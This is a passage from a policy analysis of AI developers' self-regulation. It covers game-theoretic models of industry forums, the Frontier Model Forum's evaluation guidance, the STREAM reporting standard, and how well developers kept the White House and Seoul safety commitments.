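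Scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties, even with little enforcement. In response, Downs and colleagues proposed that this happens because states mostly sign treaties that require small departures from what they would have done anyway. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. They defined the "depth" of a treaty as the difference between what it requires and what its members would have done without it.

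The same reasoning applies to developers' rules. If all five developers comply with a 2-week minimum for testing, we can't tell from their perfect record whether the agreement was valuable. A 9-week minimum with one violation might have added far more testing. Compliance figures should therefore be reported alongside a measure of how much the agreement requires developers to change, and a forum that raises its requirements should expect to need more enforcement.

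Who would enforce a forum's rules is a separate question from who would join. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, point out that models of "self-enforcing" treaties usually explain stable membership but ignore whether members comply. They analyse an arrangement in which members pay for an independent enforcer. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that strong penalties, such as trade restrictions, may lack credibility. A threat to expel a leading developer from a forum could also lack credibility, because the other members would lose its fees and information.

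### Doing more in order to avoid a law

So far the pressure has come from inside the group. A government backstop adds pressure from outside.

In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to bear the cost of organising and lobby for a law. Finally, the firms compete in the market. By cutting enough at the start, the firms can persuade consumers that lobbying isn't worth the cost.

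This works only when organising is neither too hard nor too easy. Suppose, to simplify, that a public campaign would win a legal minimum of 10 weeks of testing. If the law's supporters would give up 3 of those weeks to avoid campaigning, a voluntary minimum slightly above 7 weeks will be enough to dissuade them. If they would give up 9, they will accept anything above 1 week, which all five developers already exceed. If campaigning takes no effort, the developers have to offer the full 10 weeks, and they may prefer to risk legislation.

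If the burden of organising equals one week for the law's supporters, the developers must offer more than 9 weeks to forestall the law, which exceeds even E's practice. So outside pressure can raise standards above the best existing practice when the expected law is strict and its supporters can organise easily, provided the developers would still rather do that much than face the law. Maxwell and colleagues also find that firms can forestall a law in a wider range of cases when they coordinate their voluntary measures, which gives an industry forum a possible role.

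Maxwell and colleagues argue that companies and consumers both gain when voluntary pollution cuts head off a political campaign. Voluntary cuts raise the total that a campaign would achieve, so consumers who still choose not to campaign must be content with what they have. This result assumes that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works, and it compares self-regulation with a costly political fight. Maxwell and colleagues accept that self-regulation may leave pollution cuts even further from the ideal level than the fight would have.

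It also matters whether outsiders can judge how strong a standard is. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter laws, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. Few outsiders know whether 7 weeks is a long or short time to test an AI model, so a forum that includes every developer but sets a weak standard might forestall a law while requiring very little of its members.

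Self-regulation can also backfire on a company that does it well. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) argues that if self-regulation fails to prevent a law, regulators may demand more from the firms that have shown they can do more. E might therefore keep quiet about how cheaply it could test for 10 weeks.

### When each will do more if it is sure of the others

The worked example did not explain why each developer was willing to take two extra weeks. Askell and colleagues offer an optimistic explanation, which is that developers would be more careful if they did not fear being overtaken.

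A hypothetical developer can test for an extra month or release early. The table gives invented values for how much it likes each result.

| | Rival tests longer | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests longer | 4 | 0 |
| Developer releases early | 3 | 2 |

The best result for this developer is that both wait. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival waits. Testing longer is worthwhile if

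$$4p + 0(1-p) > 3p + 2(1-p),$$

which holds when $p$ is above two-thirds. At 60% confidence the developer releases early, and at 70% it waits. If the rival reasons in the same way, a forum that raises confidence by those ten points changes what both of them do, without fines and without any change in what they want. Game theorists call this an assurance problem or a Stag Hunt.

Now suppose releasing early while the rival waits is worth 5 instead of 3. Releasing early is then better whatever the rival does, so even complete trust that the rival will wait doesn't help. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and to solve it someone has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty that brings the 5 back down to 3. Askell and colleagues note that anything that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but not the reverse.

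Much of the disagreement between sceptics and optimists depends on which of these games developers are playing. Meetings and shared test results could raise standards considerably in the first game, but mostly won't in the second. Nobody can observe the payoffs directly, and they may change. Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder when the leading developers are closely matched, because a small head start then gains them more. They also acknowledged that the first company into a market does not always do best. Developers have less reason to race where latecomers do as well.

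Repeated releases make caution more attractive than it appears in the one-off table. A company that rushes out a model this year can expect its rivals to stop waiting next year. The effect weakens if a company believes that the next model could put it permanently ahead.

### Reputation and the wish to burden rivals

Developers share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster at one company could turn the public and legislators against them all. This gives developers with strong safety practices a reason to care about those with weak ones. Suppose A's models have a 5% chance of causing such a disaster in a given year and E's have a 1% chance. Halving A's risk removes 2.5 percentage points and halving E's removes half a point, so E gains five times as much from A's improvement as from its own. Shared reputation is therefore a better argument for raising the weakest standards than for raising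 the highest. It also gives A a reason to join a forum without changing much, if membership alone reassures its customers.

A leading company may also favour strict rules because they slow down its smaller rivals. Suppose a standard requires a secure facility that costs $50 million. That is 0.5% of annual spending for a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that spends $500 million.

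Such a rule can be strict and still do little for safety. A leader that wants to burden its rivals will favor rules that are harder for them than for itself, regardless of how much danger those rules remove. If E already writes a 300-page report on every test, it can propose that everyone must do so, which adds no work for E but forces A to hire a team of writers. Two more weeks of testing might reveal a dangerous capability, but they would burden E as much as A, so E has no competitive reason to propose them. The reporting rule counts as levelling up when judged by who has to change, but it also matters whether the new practice would catch or prevent anything.

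If E is better than A at protecting its models from theft, it may propose a security rule to hurt A, and that rule could still prevent a serious harm. But A can see what E is doing and would block the rule if it had a veto. Farrell and Simcoe quote a participant in standards work who reported that other companies resist such proposals and ask, "Why should I endorse something that you're ready to ship". Companies with no vote, such as newcomers, are easier targets, so a forum's toughest requirements may end up applying to them. Competition law determines whether a forum may exclude rivals in this way.

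### Conditions for a stricter standard

Taken together, the models suggest five conditions under which a forum is more likely to rise above existing practice:

- The members are few and have similar safety practices, so that a small concession from each is enough to pass the best of them. Similarity in capability is a different matter, because close competitors gain more from a head start.
- Members can observe one another's conduct. They can count weeks of testing more easily than they can judge "adequate" testing, although a company can also spend eight weeks on poor tests, so someone has to look at the content.
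- Leaving is costly. A member that quits should lose something it values, such as shared warnings or a label that customers require.
- The voting rule falls short of unanimity, or a neutral participant can break a deadlock, so that the least willing member does not set the level.
- There is pressure from outside, strong enough that the members expect a strict law if they do little, and informed enough that a token programme will not satisfy the people who want one.

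These conditions depend on one another. If leaving the forum had no serious consequences, majority voting would give the five developers a 6-week rule that A and B could escape by leaving. A small group of careful companies can agree on a great deal, but it leaves out the developers whose testing is weakest, and the members' caution may not last if those developers catch up. Outside pressure can make up for some of what a forum lacks, since a company that leaves a voluntary agreement would still be subject to the law.

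## What the Frontier Model Forum's documents ask of its members

If the least willing member determines how strict a shared rule is, the Frontier Model Forum's guidance should contain little beyond what every member was already doing. Outsiders can check this because the texts are public. By the end of July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, several of them about dangerous-capability evaluations.

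### Many recommendations and one minimum

The forum published its first guidance on evaluations, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, in July 2024. It interviewed safety experts at the member companies and held workshops with them to document the practices they had in common. That method favours existing practices, because one that no member follows is unlikely to come up in the interviews. The forum recommended that developers consult experts on each risk, test the finished product as well as the underlying model, and consider both ordinary and hostile users. It also advised them to vary the wording of their prompts, since a small change can produce a different answer. But it did not say how many wordings to try, so a developer could follow the advice by trying only two.

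Three documents from 2025 go into more detail. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information about biological tests into what developers should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers the tests that members run on their own models, and *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers assessments by outsiders. A 2026 brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, covers tests in languages other than English.

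| Text | Where the content came from | Recommends or describes | Number, deadline or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early best practices, July 2024 | Interviews and workshops with members' experts | Recommends | None |
| Reporting tiers, March 2025 | Expert discussions that the forum held | Recommends, with exceptions | One example question for each benchmark |
| Capability assessments, April 2025 | Mainly members' practices, with published frameworks and outside research | Mostly describes | None, though it gives typical testing times |
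| Third-party assessments, August 2025 | Approaches that members use or have considered | Mostly describes | None |
| Multilingual evaluations, July 2026 | Outside research and "emerging industry practices" | Recommends | None |

The forum's guidance on outside testing leaves developers a lot of freedom. It describes three uses for third-party evaluators. They can confirm a developer's work, for example by rerunning a test on which a model fell just short of a threshold. They can examine the model with their own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. Or they can provide expertise that the developer's staff lacks.

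However, the forum recommends all this only "where appropriate". It doesn't specify a frequency or level of access for outside testing, or a point at which it becomes compulsory. It also allows a developer's own staff to carry out some of the open-ended assessments, if they are independent enough of the teams that did the original tests. A member that never gave outsiders access to its models could still claim to have followed the guidance. The forum was cautious because few organisations could do this testing rigorously and securely, and there were no technical standards to make their results comparable.

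### Three ways to assess a dangerous capability

The forum's April 2025 report is its fullest account of how developers decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. It distinguishes three types of assessment, which differ in cost and in what they can establish.

A **relative capability assessment** compares a new model with one the developer has already evaluated. If the older model was safe without special safeguards and the new one scores lower on every biology benchmark, the developer can infer that the new one is safe too. It can infer the same if the two models are about equally capable and the new one will have the safeguards that made the older one safe. These tests are mostly automated and take days. They become less reliable as a model approaches a threshold, because benchmark scores are only loosely connected to what an attacker could do.

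Small improvements can also add up. If each of five releases scores three points above the last, every comparison with the previous release looks reassuring, but the fifth scores 15 points above the model that the developer originally judged safe. The forum notes that many developers may decide in advance how large an increase in scores, or how long a period of time, will trigger fuller testing, but it does not suggest a figure for either.

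A **bottleneck assessment** tests a model for a skill that experts believe attackers lack. If novices cannot carry out the laboratory procedures for making a weapon, and the model cannot help them, that obstacle remains however much the model knows about viruses. If the model performs poorly, the test can establish that the risk is low, provided the experts chose the right obstacle. Strong performance is a reason to add safeguards or test further, though it does not prove that the model is dangerous. These assessments can miss attackers who use one model to generate ideas and another to work out the details.

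A **threat simulation assessment** simulates a large part of an attack using harmless stand-ins. The uplift trial with two groups of novices is an example. Such an assessment can show that a model that does well on narrow questions is of little use in practice, and it can quantify the extra risk without assuming that any one skill is decisive. But a small trial may fail to detect a real effect, and participants working in a laboratory the researchers provide don't face all of an attacker's difficulties. These trials are also expensive, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests they may suit periodic checks of overall risk better than testing every new model.

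The forum did not turn this account into a rule. For a model that overcomes every known bottleneck, it could have required a threat simulation before release, for example, but it wrote that developers "may" add precautionary safeguards or include the model for further assessment. It also reported that bottleneck assessments near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, but did not ask members to allow that much time.

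The forum called the report a snapshot of current practices and said that any other method that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions "may be equally valid". This lets developers adopt new, better tests, but it also lets a developer use none of the three types and still claim to be consistent with the report, since nobody is responsible for deciding whether the developer's own method is rigorous. The report also gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to require more safeguards.

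### STREAM, a reporting standard from outside the forum

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) shows that a standard can be much more specific than this. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors include researchers at METR, which evaluates models; SecureBio, a biosecurity group; GovAI, a research institute; and Stanford University. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

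STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories: the threat a test addresses, how its designers built and scored it, how evaluators got the best performance out of the model, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the conclusions. Meeting a criterion's minimum earns half a point, and meeting its fuller requirement earns one point. The table compares some of the criteria with what the forum had written.

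| Item | The forum's texts of March and April 2025 | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | One for each benchmark, with dangerous details removed | One with a sample answer; for full credit, a statement of whether it is typical |
| Human performance | Reported when the study involves human participants | Reported, or an explanation of why not and another point of comparison |
| How evaluators drew out the model's abilities | Details for trusted experts only; general principles may be public | Details in the report, or confirmation by an independent party that has seen them |
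| Scores that would signal danger | Some developers sometimes fix their criteria in advance | Stated in the report, along with whether the developer fixed them before the test |
| Time to interpret results before release | "Sufficient time" for assessments | The length of time, stated in the report |

STREAM therefore asks for more disclosure than the forum does, particularly about decisions that might embarrass a developer. It also handles secrecy better. The forum tells developers which details to keep within trusted networks, but does not require them to show those details to anyone. Under STREAM, a developer that withholds something sensitive can still earn credit if it gives the information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for it in the report.

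STREAM is less demanding in other respects. It covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's count in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. STREAM's criteria also cover only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks by describing a bad test completely.

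Outsiders could write a stricter standard than this one. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid giving safety teams much extra work, and they changed or removed criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive. SecureBio also has an interest in the matter, because all three developers that GovAI researchers later scored had used versions of its virology test.

### What members did before and after

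*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between 16 April and 27 June 2025, after the forum's brief on reporting tiers but before STREAM.

On its best-reported test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. The best figure for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5 of 19. Across all the reports, Reed and colleagues found 8 of the 23 criteria that at least one developer fully met, 8 more that at least one partly met, and 7 that none met. If STREAM had been compulsory in full, it would have required more than any of these reports provided on 15 of the 23 criteria.

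These scores depend on judgement, and all three scorers had helped to write STREAM. However, two of them usually scored each test independently, and they sent their findings to the companies for comment before finishing. The reports they chose were among the most detailed at the time, so the average frontier developer probably did worse.

The scores and some other records make it possible to check four of the forum's recommendations, and one that it decided not to make.

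The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) identified a consensus that a model crosses a critical threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use biological weapons. The forum found this threshold by comparing its members' published frameworks. All six already contained some version of it, so the forum was writing down existing policy and no member had to add anything.

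The forum also left some differences between its members' versions unresolved. OpenAI measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was currently available. Suppose 20% of novices could finish a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 35% can with today's tools, and 45% can with a new model. The model adds 25 percentage points by the first comparison and only 10 by the second. A shared baseline would have made some members change their frameworks, but the forum called the right baseline an open question. It also left "significant" undefined and suggested that agreeing on a meaning might be useful in future.

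A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, even though an attacker could get round the refusals. In April 2025 the forum therefore listed testing a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions among "common good practices". Six days earlier, OpenAI's o3 report had described tests on such a version. Anthropic described the same practice for Claude Opus 4 in May. But *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found no mention of it for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

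On paper, this recommendation brought members that apparently did not follow the practice up to the standard of those that already did. Google may have tested such a version without reporting it, but its report, published two months after the forum's, showed no sign of a change.

A benchmark score means little to a reader who doesn't know how well people do on the same questions. OpenAI and Anthropic compared their models' scores with people's in reports of February 2025, which the forum later cited as examples. The forum's March brief asked developers to report human performance when their methods involve human participants. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test in their spring reports, but Reed and colleagues found none in Gemini's. When they added human scores from other sources, they found that Gemini beat human experts on three of six tests and may have equalled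 them on the other three.

Google did not clearly breach the recommendation, since a company that only runs a set of questions through its model can say that no people took part. The sources also do not all agree, as the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions some human baselines for the same model.

In March 2025, the forum recommended that every report on a benchmark include an example question with the dangerous details removed. At least one member already knew how to do this, because OpenAI had published such a question about biology in a 2024 study. None of the three model reports included one. Without an example, readers could not tell whether one of Anthropic's tests, a set of 33 private questions about biological weapons, required the model to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

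Judged against the members' model reports, this was the forum's clearest attempt to raise the best practice. If OpenAI's earlier study counts too, it was levelling up. Either way, the members did not follow it that spring. OpenAI's o3 report came only 29 days after the brief, which may have been too little time to change a nearly finished report, but Google had more than three months.

**How evaluators drew out the model's abilities.** The same model can score much better with more computing time, better prompts or extra tools, so outsiders need to know what evaluators tried. None of the three reports gave full details, and the forum's March brief did not ask for them. According to a footnote in the brief, many experts wanted public disclosure, but there was "not sufficient consensus" to include it.

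A requirement that many experts supported failed because others disagreed, much as the models of unanimous bargaining would predict. But the stated objection was that the details might help attackers, which is different from a company refusing extra work. The forum also suggested publishing information that is less sensitive, such as how many hours evaluators spent.

No single developer was best at everything. For the virology test, only Google gave labelled margins of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. If a standard required both, each requirement would count as levelling up, because at least one member already met it, yet all three companies would have to improve their reports. A forum could therefore achieve a good deal by asking each member to adopt the best practices of the others, without inventing any new ones.

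If later reports include example questions, that will not prove the forum's brief was the cause. OpenAI had published an example question before the brief existed, STREAM has since called for them too, and developers read each other's reports. Better evidence would be a company naming the brief as its reason, or members changing their reports soon after the brief's publication while comparable non-members did not.

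Current grades alone can't show whether the forum has raised its members' standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The members did better than xAI, which is not a member, but the companies that founded the forum may have been ahead from the start. Meta's lower grade after two years of membership suggests that the forum has not made its members' practices equal.

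### The case for describing before prescribing

The Frontier Model Forum has an argument for keeping its guidance loose. In 2024 it pointed out that the measurement of AI safety was immature and that researchers had little scientific consensus to rely on. In April 2025, when it began its series of technical reports, it observed that developers' frameworks were similar in structure but that companies applied them very differently. It hoped that describing those practices would support later standards, which would let outsiders compare different companies' assurances.

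The virology test shows why fixing a rule too early can be a mistake. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o1 and the newer o3 scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. If the forum had required the easier version in early 2025, every member would have had to use a test that could not detect o3's improvement over o1.

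But this is an argument against fixing the content of tests, and it applies less to some other rules. A developer can state which version it used, how many questions it asked and what score would have worried it, even if the test turns out to be poor. Requiring this would help an immature science, because other researchers could find mistakes sooner. A minimum testing period also doesn't depend on which test is best.

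Waiting to set rules also carries a risk. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that, according to experts, the testing of frontier models was falling behind their capabilities. This supports the forum's claim that the science is immature, but if the gap keeps growing, rules may always seem premature to developers.

If description is a first stage, the forum's texts should have become firmer between 2024 and 2026. They did become more specific, moving from general advice in July 2024 to lists of test types that December, then to reporting, thresholds and methods in 2025. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) was the forum's first technical report on applying frameworks to a single kind of risk.

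The multilingual brief of July 2026 is also more critical of existing practice than anything in the 2024 guidance. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that tests for weapons and advanced cyber capabilities are mostly in English, although attackers aren't limited to English. It cited a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest of those tested, especially outside English. Automated grades also differed from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

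The forum therefore recommended that native speakers carry out adversarial tests, that developers check automated graders separately in each language, and that they report results by language instead of as one average. Most developers would have to do more than before to follow this advice. It is less clear whether it would also raise the best practice, because the forum did not identify which of these steps any member already took. The forum also proposed sorting languages into tiers, with the fullest testing for those that matter most, but it did not give a number for any tier, so a developer could put English and Spanish in the top tier and claim to have followed the advice.

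Other questions remain open. No brief published up to July 2026 is devoted to the meaning of "significant" uplift, a question the forum had raised 14 months earlier. Its list of publications also contains no separate follow-up to the report on third-party assessments, although the forum had planned one that would relate its terms to existing testing standards. The forum also starts the process again when new dangers appear. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), issued on 31 July 2026, offers preliminary concerns and "considerations" about AI agents that operate specialised biological software.

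The forum may expect another body to write the firm rules. Its mission includes supporting standards, and in September 2025 it commented on NIST's outline for a testing standard. That would explain why its own documents contain so few requirements, but it leaves members with little to comply with until another body acts. The multilingual brief still lists standard norms for disclosing methods and results as future work, almost 16 months after the forum first set out what developers should publish.

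## Whether joint commitments are kept, and who checks

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance contains so few firm requirements that a member could hardly break it. Developers have made more definite promises to governments, to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither set of promises came with penalties, so how well the companies have kept them shows what they do when only their reputations are at stake.

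### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple the following July. They promised to:

- red-team their models, both internally and with outside experts;
- share information about dangerous capabilities with other companies and governments;
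- protect unreleased model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests;
- do research on risks to society;
- help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Nobody recorded what each company was already doing, so it is hard to say how far the promises went beyond existing practice. The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released. The September text broadened this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version specified how much work a promise required, so a company could keep its promise to red-team with two testers or two hundred.

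*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team then settled the rest.

| Share of indicators met | Companies |
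|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 50–53% | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 37–47% | Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

All 16 companies met two of the indicators. One was reporting what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. The other was belonging to an information-sharing body, and joining a large US government consortium was enough to meet it. The companies did much worse on the promises closest to dangerous-capability evaluations. Only five had published safety evaluations, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming for every type of risk listed in the text.

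The average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The difference is due to Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed table and zero in the text.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Except for the promise about public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish anything. The scoring was also generous in places, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did other things that went against the commitment.

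By the end of 2024, 29 of the 30 indicators had been met by at least one company, and 27 of those were still unmet by at least one other. If practice had looked like that in July 2023, keeping the commitments would mostly have meant some companies catching up with what others already did. But the scores describe practice 17 months later, and some companies may have been meeting their indicators all along. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that future commitments require companies to report what they changed.

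The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that the forum made them more careful. Some of the other signatories barely develop models, so promises about protecting model weights made little sense for them. Membership itself also earned points, because the researchers counted it as a way of sharing information about risks, though that indicator accounts for only 3 of the 33 points separating the two groups. Crediting the forum would require the members' scores from before it existed.

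### Whether Seoul produced new safety frameworks

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. They agreed to assess their models' risks before deployment, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold, and publish a frontier safety framework covering all this. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

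*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted before the summit. The promise to publish a framework therefore mostly formalized what these three signatories already did, but it raised standards at any company that had no framework and kept the promise.

Many companies published their frameworks late or not at all. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 signatories just after the deadline of 10 February 2025 and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had no published framework, including all three Chinese ones. Excluding the three early adopters, about half of the signatories (nine of 17) had published one.

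The summit was probably one reason, because it gave companies a public deadline. Siméon Campos, who heads the risk-management group SaferAI, told Semafor that many of them had not been writing down their plans at all (*AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). But lawmakers in the European Union and California were also moving to require such documents, and Amazon and Meta had just joined the Frontier Model Forum, which expects its members to publish guidelines.

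The latest independent ratings allow a rough comparison between companies that signed the Seoul commitments and companies that did not. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows each company's overall grade beside its record on the commitments.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published framework | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
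|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | No | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not a full one | Not rated | F |

Five of the seven signatories had a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories did. This is consistent with the Seoul commitments having an effect, but both non-signatories and one of the two signatories without a framework are Chinese, so the difference may have more to do with where the companies are based than with whether they signed.

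A framework also doesn't guarantee good practice. The reviewers complained that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. Creating that link was the main purpose of the Seoul promise. Of the eight companies graded twice, four got a lower grade the second time and only Meta got a higher one.

Different reviewers might have given higher grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not return the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models for others to adapt.

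Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

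Stelling and colleagues also calculated that an imaginary company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. Even Anthropic would have to promise much more to match that. The scores measure written commitments, not conduct, and the benchmark builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers, who are at SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is very demanding for a field this young.

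### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI wrote in its announcement that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

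The argument for such a clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can get instructions for a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's refusal to provide them stops few attackers, while its filters still inconvenience honest users. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause of the new framework.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and another developer releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. The last condition would let OpenAI lower its own rate to anything above 60%. The third condition might stop it well before that, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful company could lower the minimum for all of them without joining a forum. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk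 relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise made in earlier versions. The company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that stops alone falls behind, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

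Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It opens with the industry-wide recommendations and has separate sections on the company's own safety roadmap, its risk reports and the outside review of those reports. An appendix contains commitments related to competitors. The measures moved to the industry-wide list include RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting model weights from highly capable attackers. GovAI stressed that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

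The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and argued that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, whose most demanding promise was not to proceed without adequate safeguards. Critics can also reply to Anthropic that if it always meant its pledge to depend on its rivals, it could have written that condition in from the start. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

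Anthropic's reasoning is what the bargaining models would predict for a developer that doubts whether its rivals will wait. Anthropic is more candid about this in the new policy than in the old one, and the new list of recommendations gives other companies something definite to agree to. But a recommendation is weaker than a conditional promise, because developers can recommend a measure to one another for years without adopting it. If five developers each promise to adopt Security Level 4 once the other four have signed the same promise, all five are bound when the last one signs.

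### What developers do with outsiders' findings

Outsiders can see when a company rewords its policy, but they usually can't see whether its staff follow it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and names only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as having committed to commission outside reviews of their compliance. In April 2026, Anthropic also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

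Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 public reports on frontier models and classifies 68% of them as internal. The same few third-party evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

When outsiders find a danger, there is seldom a public record of the developer acting on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, covers reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers narrowed down the findings in stages.

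| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may be a hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met set criteria for significant risk | 179 |
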